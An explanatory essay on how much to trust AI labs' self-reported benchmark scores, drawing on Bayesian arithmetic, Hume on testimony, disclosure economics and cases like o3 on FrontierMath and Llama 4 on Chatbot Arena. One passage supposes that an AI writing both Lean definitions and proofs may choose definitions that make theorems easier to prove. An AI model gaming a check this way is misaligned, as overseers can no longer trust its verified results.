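The false-alarm rate is therefore 64%, although the rate for each test alone was 5%. The announcement is only about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 / 0.64), so it raises the outsider's belief from 10% to about 13%.

An outside team then tests the method, and it passes. The test passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 18, so this result raises the belief to about 74%. The outside test has the same 5% false-alarm rate as each of the lab's tests, but it is much stronger evidence because the team ran it only once and would have reported a failure.

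| Attempts by the lab | Chance of a false success to report | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the outside check too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | 23% | 31% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 13% | 74% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% | 66% |

With 50 attempts, the announcement leaves the belief where it started.

The calculation assumes that luck in one attempt is independent of luck in the others. If all 20 versions had the same flaw, they might succeed or fail together. If they always did, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%, and the announcement would raise the belief to 67%. Real attempts are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. The calculation also assumes that the lab would announce a real success 90% of the time, however many versions it tried.

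The more important assumption is that the outside test doesn't share the error that produced the lab's result. If the model had seen the test questions during training, an outsider who used the same questions would get the same inflated score. This is a real possibility with some benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, kept the funding secret until it announced its o3 model, and gave only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Suppose half of all false claims have a flaw that the outside test shares, so that the test always passes them. The test would then pass about 53% of false claims instead of 5%, and a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true from 13% to only 21%.

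Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a lab made. Someone who thinks one attempt and 20 attempts are equally likely should average the two false-alarm rates, which gives about 35%, and put the probability that the announcement is true at 22%. A lab that made only one attempt could raise that probability to 67% by proving it made only one, for example by publicly naming the test before running it.

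Publishing every attempt has a similar effect. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI released its attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level maths problems. Experts found that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in was wrong, and after hearing from them the company thought at least five of the others were probably correct. That record is less impressive than a single announced success but far more informative, because readers can see the failures.

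### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for demanding more evidence for stranger claims. In his essay on miracles, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he considers a report that someone saw a dead man come back to life. Either the event happened, or the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume compares the two possibilities and would "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the less likely one.

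In terms of probability, testimony makes a claim more likely than not when

P(claim true) × P(testimony if true) > P(claim false) × P(testimony if false)

If a claim has a 1% prior probability, a lab's announcement can still make it more likely true than false. Assuming the lab would certainly announce the claim if it were true, this requires that the lab had less than about a 1% chance of announcing it if it were false. A lower prior means that false announcements must be rarer, but ordinary testimony can sometimes meet that standard.

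Hume's contemporary Richard Price made this point with a lottery example, which Earman analyses in *Hume's Abject Failure* using Bayes' rule. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that ticket 79 won. The probability that 79 won was one in 1,000 before the report and is 90% after it, provided that a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any losing ticket. There are 999 losing tickets, so the chance of the witness wrongly naming 79 is only about one in 10,000.

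The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace compared this with drawing a ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says the ball was white. The prior is again one in 1,000, but now the chance that the witness is right is only one in 112. Every mistake about a black ball produces a report of "white", so false reports of white are common.

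A witness's interest in the answer can make their report about the lottery as unreliable as the one about the urn. If the witness has bet on ticket 79 and names it whenever they make a false report, the chance that 79 won also falls to one in 112.

A lab's claim that its model is the best at coding is weak evidence until someone checks it, because luck, a generous test setup or a choice of favourable benchmarks would each lead to the same announcement. OpenAI's theorem about matrix multiplication deserved considerable belief even before the outside check that settled the matter. Few people would have bet on exactly 9/4 in advance, but a lab that wanted to exaggerate could have chosen from many other results and had no obvious reason to choose that one. OpenAI also published a proof that a computer could check, so any error would probably have come to light within days.

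Hume also gives an example of a low prior going wrong. An Indian prince who had never seen ice refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", even though he was wrong. Earman replies that the prince must have seen other substances change state, such as molten metal turning solid, and so shouldn't have considered frost almost impossible. Researchers who in late 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium-rank maths problem until about 2054 were in a similar position. By the time one was solved in 2026, AI had already won olympiad gold, which gave them a reason to raise their prior.

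Earman considers the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof a platitude that Hume's opponents already accepted. In his view, the useful task is to estimate how often a particular kind of witness makes a particular kind of false report, and that seems right for labs too. Someone who only repeats the maxim can reject any surprising result without asking how it might have come about if it were false.

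Many witnesses can also make up for a low prior. Suppose each witness would report an event with a probability of 90% if it happened and 60% if it didn't. One such report is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the ratios multiply if the witnesses form their reports independently, so 12 reports would raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 57%. News reports of a launch usually aren't independent. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning that the two figures came from different scaffolds.

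### What a missing score means

So far the evidence has been what labs say. Economists have also worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

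*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version. The seller can always reveal all the facts, so they will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves buyers with an opinion at least as high as the full truth would. But rational buyers' opinions match the facts on average. If those opinions are never lower than the facts justify, they can never be higher either, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

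Several of the theory's conditions fail for AI labs, so its implication that a lab has something to hide when it leaves out a benchmark is usually too strong.

A missing benchmark score is clear evidence of a bad result only if readers know the lab ran the benchmark. Suppose half of all models would do well on some benchmark, and labs publish the score only if it is good. If every lab runs the benchmark, a missing score means a bad one. But if each lab has only a 60% chance of running it, a model with no score still has a 29% chance of being good at it. If the chance of running it is 10%, that figure rises to 47%, so a missing score is almost no evidence of a bad result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the seller stays silent, buyers can't tell a bad result from no result, so they rate some bad products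 too highly.

When a lab reports no score on a benchmark, outsiders often can't tell whether it never ran the test or kept the result to itself. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, and the public record didn't show which had happened.

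Disclosure also has to be free. TNW reports that one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, which is trivial for OpenAI but might not be for a small developer. Buyers may not know what disclosure costs a particular seller, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that this uncertainty can lead sellers to disclose mostly bad news.

Milgrom considers a seller who has many facts and a buyer who can absorb only a few, so the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown. This is probably the best model of a launch post, whose readers can't take in everything either. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases by six labs in the year to October 2026 and found 26 different public coding benchmarks among their results. A lab whose model beats its rival on only half of those could still fill a table with 13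 wins. Leaving out any one benchmark is normal, but the table as a whole is a favourable selection of results.

Readers need to be able to verify what a lab reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 95% lacked at least one of two basic settings needed to reproduce them. OpenAI had reported only 27 of the 213, so most of the incomplete results came from outside the company.

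A missing benchmark score is more suspicious if the lab published one for its previous model, its rivals still report theirs, and the benchmark is cheap to run, because the lab then almost certainly knows the score. If there is a 95% chance that the lab ran the benchmark, leaving the score out lowers the chance that it was good from 50% to about 5%. This assumes the lab has no other reason to drop the benchmark, such as leaked questions or scores that have reached the maximum.

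### What labs gain and risk by exaggerating

Strong results bring customers and, as Forlini notes, can help a lab hire engineers and researchers. They also matter to investors. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion when it went public. News that raised that valuation by 1% would add at least $15bn.

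A lab's incentive to exaggerate depends on the chance of discovery as well as the gain. If discovery would hurt a lab five times as much as a false claim would help it, the claim would be worth making only when the chance of discovery was below 20%. The chance is usually much higher for a model that anyone can use. For example, Forlini used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post to show that several Astra figures had changed within hours. The reported hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models.

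The risk of being caught quickly does less to discourage labs from selecting favorable results or describing them too broadly, because a lab can point to a footnote and lose little. A correction may also come too late to matter, after many customers have chosen a model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that labs report most scores for leading models themselves, and that outside verification follows weeks or months after release.

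Claims about unreleased models are harder to test, so they deserve less trust when the only evidence is the lab's word. Even public access doesn't always reveal what a model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy about a day later, after researchers accused it of sabotage. If an outsider failed to reproduce a research result before the reversal, the restriction might have been the cause, rather than a lack of ability in the model.

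Legal liability is the strongest deterrent to false claims, but it covers only some statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) registers its shares under the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue over materially false statements in the filing. They can also sue over omissions that make it misleading, which partly discourages the company from withholding information. A boast in such a document therefore deserves more weight than the same boast on social media. Other fraud laws may apply to the social media post, but vague praise rarely leads to a successful lawsuit.

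### Reasons to say less

Labs sometimes gain by making their models appear weaker or safer than they are, because a powerful model can attract government restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, according to Fortune (2026).

Investors can also reward a lab for sounding reassuring about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger from AI in its filing and treats most problems of controlling it as ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making AI that improves AI central to the business plan. A lab can thus have an incentive, in the same document, both to overstate what its technology will do and to understate what could go wrong.

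A lab's warning that its own model is dangerous also advertises how capable the model is, so it may not deserve the extra trust we usually give people who report bad news about themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the opposite incentive, to keep quiet. A lab has verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets others defend themselves, which benefits the lab by an amount b, but it costs k to prepare and may spur a rival to work faster. If the rival does this with probability x, at a loss of K to the lab, the lab publishes when

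k ≤ b − K × x

A lab that is far ahead has more to lose from a faster rival, so it publishes less often. Suppose 60% of the labs with evidence worth a warning are far ahead. Publishing a finding gains any lab 2.3, but half the time a rival responds by speeding up, which loses the lab 3 if it is far ahead and 1 if it is not. Preparation costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a lab publishes only when it expects a net gain. Labs that are far ahead then publish 8% of their findings and the others publish 18%, so only 40% of the published warnings come from labs that are far ahead.

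This reverses the lesson of Grossman's apples, because the lab that has made the most progress now has the most reason to stay silent. In the model, a warning reveals nothing directly about the lab's progress, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its April warning. The model still gives a good reason not to treat a lab's silence about dangerous abilities as evidence that its AI systems lack them.

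Safety thresholds create a similar problem, since a lab that reports crossing one may have to adopt costly safeguards. Webull reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and said its models had not reached its own threshold for extra safeguards. A lab just above the threshold would have reason to say the same, so the rating alone is modest evidence. But Anthropic also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. That admission is more credible than the rating, since a lab has little to gain by casting doubt on its own safety claims.

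## How often do labs' own scores hold up when others measure them?

On simple tests, labs' scores are usually within a few percentage points of what outsiders measure. On harder tests that let a model use tools or think for a long time, outsiders have sometimes measured less than half the lab's score. In the best-documented cases, the lab had tested a different version of the model or given it more computing power, and seems not to have invented the number.

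### Eight models on a science test

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI chose one leading model from each of eight developers and compared each model's published score with the score Epoch measured itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
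| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

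But this comparison could only have detected large exaggerations. A gap has to reach about two standard errors to count as significant, so xAI could have added nearly 4 points to Grok 4's score, and Anthropic 6 points to Claude's, without producing a significant gap.

Six of the seven scores that labs reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's. The average gap across all seven is 1.1 points, or roughly two questions out of 198. Mistral is excluded because it published no score of its own, and Epoch AI instead used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. If a lab's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small upward bias.

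The standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty in the comparison, too. If a model got 73% right on 198 questions drawn at random from a large pool, the random selection would give a standard error of about 3.1 points, which is nearly all of the 3.2 points shown for Claude. But Anthropic and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Comparing the answers question by question could have detected smaller gaps, but labs rarely publish individual answers.

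One model per developer is also a small sample. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for an earlier model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's benchmarking site gives an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because labs often don't publish their prompts. Outside testers sometimes disagree with each other too. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports scores 3–4 points below Google's for two Gemini releases and says the testing company Artificial Analysis found the same. Epoch AI, however, came within 1.6 points of one of those two Google figures, the 86.4% in the table.

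We should also expect labs to report GPQA scores accurately, because the test needs no tools, each answer is a single letter, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it cheaply.

### o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult maths problems, is much harder to rerun. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that models can't learn the answers. In December 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%.

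People outside OpenAI couldn't use o3 until April 2025. Two days after its release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. There had already been a similar gap with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python, while Epoch AI got 11%.

OpenAI had also published lower scores. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. The headlines used the higher scores, but anyone who had relied on the lower ones would have been about right both times.

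Several things could have produced the gap:

**Computing power.** At the launch, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation on each problem. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested the same preview of o3. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives scores of 75.7% in an ordinary run and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. Glazer had read o3-mini's working from its high-scoring FrontierMath run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught and fixed its own mistakes. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

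OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had shown in December. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, on the same puzzles where the preview had scored 76%. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and given it less computing power. The preview had also trained on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the chat tuning or the reduced computing power.

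**Problem set.** OpenAI may have used an earlier collection of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one of 290. This can't explain the whole gap between their scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger collection included all of the earlier problems, the same model would have scored at least 15.5% on it (45 out of 290), even if it solved none of the new ones.

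OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini depended on letting the model run Python. Epoch AI's published test settings also let models run Python, so access to it probably isn't the main reason for the gap, but OpenAI's scaffold may have made better use of it. Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap each of these causes explains.

The 25% score was also easy to misread. When Glazer first saw it, he expected o3 to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad easily. The essay's author, a former olympiad silver medallist, then tried o3-mini and knew of no recent olympiad problem that it could solve. FrontierMath problems require a number or another short answer, while olympiad problems require proofs. Glazer's expectation was too early but not absurd, since other AI systems reached gold-medal level that July.

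### Had OpenAI seen the answers?

A dispute over FrontierMath's funding broke out in January 2025, between the announcement of o3 and its release. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission, which it got only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow it to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them were never told. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them.

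OpenAI could therefore have trained on the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a verbal agreement forbade this, and OpenAI staff said the company downloaded the problems only long after finalizing its training data. But *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that a lab could still benefit without training on the problems, by using them to check which of its training methods work best.

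Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the gap in scores. A model that had memorised the answers would also have done well when Epoch AI tested it, but the released o3 and o3-mini scored about 10%.

For later models, Epoch AI could compare problems that OpenAI holds with ones it doesn't. "Tier 4" is FrontierMath's hardest section.

| Model and section | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions it lacks |
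|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro, which did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. That would be unlikely if the model had learned the answers. Only the last row shows a difference in the direction a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of that model's differences is significant. But OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The comparison rules out a large advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but not a modest one. It also doesn't cover the December 2024 version of o3, which Epoch AI never had the chance to test.

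### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered one version on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes, and released a different one for download. Meta labelled the entry "experimental" but, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, did not mention that the result didn't apply to the downloadable version. Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the site then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

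Meta's GPQA score for a model from the same launch held up reasonably well, at 69.8% against Epoch AI's 67.0%. So we shouldn't trust all of a lab's published numbers equally.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before the launch, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and the researchers found no academic lab that had tested any. Some of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the site. Arena, which runs the site, replied in *Our response* that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

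The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains by picking its best version. Arena objected that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

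Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck. Suppose a company enters two identical versions of a model and each score has a standard error of about 11 points, roughly what the researchers found when they tried this. Picking the higher score gains about 6 points on average, and that gain will disappear as new votes come in. But if voters really do prefer one version, its lead will last. When the researchers entered two different versions of another model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

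Arena thinks it is good that companies can find their best version this way. This helps users who share the voters' preferences, but other people can then learn less from a high rank about how the model will do at their own work. Arena agreed to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't correct for tuning a model to the voters.

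### Honest reasons for different scores

Two careful testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI identified many of the causes in a review of its own work. The table combines some of its examples with cases from OpenAI and ARC Prize.

| What varies | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness settings | An open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, within the range of chance |
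| Scaffold | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Software connection to the model | A MiniMax model on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user | 23 points, by MiniMax's account |
| Tasks left out | OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks | A score of 70% could be 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500 |
| Missing answers | o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI-1 | 82% of the answers it returned, or about 30% if missing answers count as wrong |

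The scaffold matters most when the model has a long task, which leaves a lot of room for dispute. Reiter (2025) reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had. Reiter accused OpenAI of gaming the test, but granted that its changes might be justified. A lab has good reason to build a scaffold for its own model if it wants to know the most the model can do, but comparing two models requires the same scaffold for both.

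Outside testers of open models often rent access from a company that hosts the model, and Epoch AI found this to be the largest source of error. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy. In one case OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, didn't send Amazon the correct setting for how much the model should reason, so an open OpenAI model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. If the tester counts each failure as a wrong answer, the outside score is too low.

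Outsiders make other mistakes that lower scores. A few older models got about 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't write their answers in the required format. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving both, which raised its score by about 4 points. In June it released a new edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When a lab's score is higher than an outsider's, some of the gap may therefore come from the outsider's mistakes.

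### When the test questions have leaked

If the test questions were in a model's training data, both the lab's score and the score from an outside rerun with the same questions will be inflated. The questions can end up there by accident, since labs train on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions get copied.

One way to detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data is to compare its scores on questions published before and after that data ends. *Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes such a test on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse on exercises published after their training data ended or after their release. Newer exercises could be harder, so a fair comparison also needs either a model that saw neither group or a check on difficulty. Labs can filter out exact copies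 of test questions, but paraphrases get through.

Models that can search the web may also find the answer during the test. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Mathematicians also use earlier papers, so whether this counts against the score depends on what the test is meant to measure.

### What comparisons from 2026 found

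The broadest comparison, SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), examined 194 pairs of scores, each pair from a developer and an outsider testing the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

This is much more than the 1-point average on GPQA, but it probably overstates how far labs exaggerate. Most of the outside scores come from standard setups, while labs tend to use the setup that suits their model. A minority of large gaps also pulls up the average. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* explains that an AI model did much of the matching and the team's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which versions of a model it selected.

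The gaps on GPQA itself had almost vanished by 2026. *GPQA Diamond*, from There's AI For That, lists self-reported scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.6% for GPT-5.5. LabIndex gives Artificial Analysis' figures for the same models as 94.1% and 93.5%. Each gap is smaller than half a question. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for disagreement, though, so the small gaps are weak evidence about harder tests.

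New private tests have produced less flattering results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests, CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. This difference could arise even if DeepSeek reported every score accurately. It may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have trained on material close to the public questions.

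CAISI also reviewed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Its developer called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own coding test. CAISI may be biased, since it is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, and others can't rerun its test because it is unpublished.

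Outside evaluators seldom report higher scores than the labs do in these comparisons. In Epoch AI's GPQA table, DeepSeek R1 is the only model whose outside score is higher than its self-reported one, and the 0.2-point gap is negligible.

Many models launch without an outside score. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open models included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the 40, the developer had copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. A lead over a rival may then come from a difference in test setup, even if both scores are accurate.

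### How much to discount a score

The discount should depend mainly on how the lab ran the test. If the lab gives several scores, start with the one that used the least computing power, the fewest attempts and a model that the public can use. Then adjust for what remains:

| Test setup | What to expect from the released model in an ordinary setup | Supporting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, no tools, released model | 1–2 points lower; occasionally much more | GPQA Diamond, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception |
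| The lab's own scaffold | Possibly 10–15 points lower | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified |
| Unreleased version, or much more computing power | Anywhere from a third to 70% of the lab's score | o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath; o3 on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Version tuned for the test | No reliable estimate; wait for the released version's score | Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena |
| Public questions that may have leaked | No reliable estimate; wait for results on new or private questions | LeetCode exercises; DeepSeek V4 |

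These figures come from a handful of cases, several of which became known because the gap was large, so they are closer to a worst case than an average. The discounts also overlap, because a lab that uses an unreleased model will often use its own scaffold too, so adding them would count the same gap twice.

For comparisons between models, the size of the lead matters more than the score. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* advises readers to believe large gaps and give small ones little weight. If one lab reports 80% on a software benchmark with its own scaffold and a rival has 74% with a standard one, the scaffold alone could explain the 6-point gap. The same gap would be much stronger evidence if one outsider had tested both models the same way.

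The discount applies when judging models people can use now. The original score is still useful for forecasting AI progress, because it may show what cheaper models will soon do. OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath was a poor guide to the o3 it released in April 2025, but by that December, OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

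## What does each kind of outside check establish?

A lab that announces a discovery usually makes several claims at once, and an outside check usually tests only one of them. For example, "Our AI has solved a famous problem" implies that the solution is correct, that nobody had found it before, that the AI did the work with little human help, that the work cost roughly what the lab says, and that the same system could solve other hard problems.

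Suppose an outsider gives each of the five claims a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The whole announcement then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being right. Proving that the solution is correct raises that chance only to 0.9⁴, or 66%.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check correctness more thoroughly than anyone can check the other claims. In Lean, someone writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as computer code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. It makes no difference whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, or whether anyone understands it.

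People still have some work to do after the kernel accepts a proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

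Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website applied these questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved. This is one site's audit of itself, but nearly all the problems it found were in how people described the proofs.

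Buzzard's example of a bad formal statement concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so a finished proof rules out this kind of error. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the statement to numbers below ten, it could be proved, but the proof would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

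Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against accidental mistakes, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false, but it is weaker evidence when an AI writes both the definitions and the proof, because the AI may settle on definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

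OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers shows that a paper can come with Lean code without its main theorem being proved in Lean. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems had Lean code by mid-November, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and it warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

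OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helped. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, three papers withdrawn at random would all lack it 17% of the time (0.55³). The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof broken by a sign error.

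### How people have fooled the checker

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). When a program asked for a piece of text starting far beyond the text's end, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled software returned the entire text. These two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The fake proof needed an extra axiom that lets the output of compiled software count as evidence, so anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the problem.

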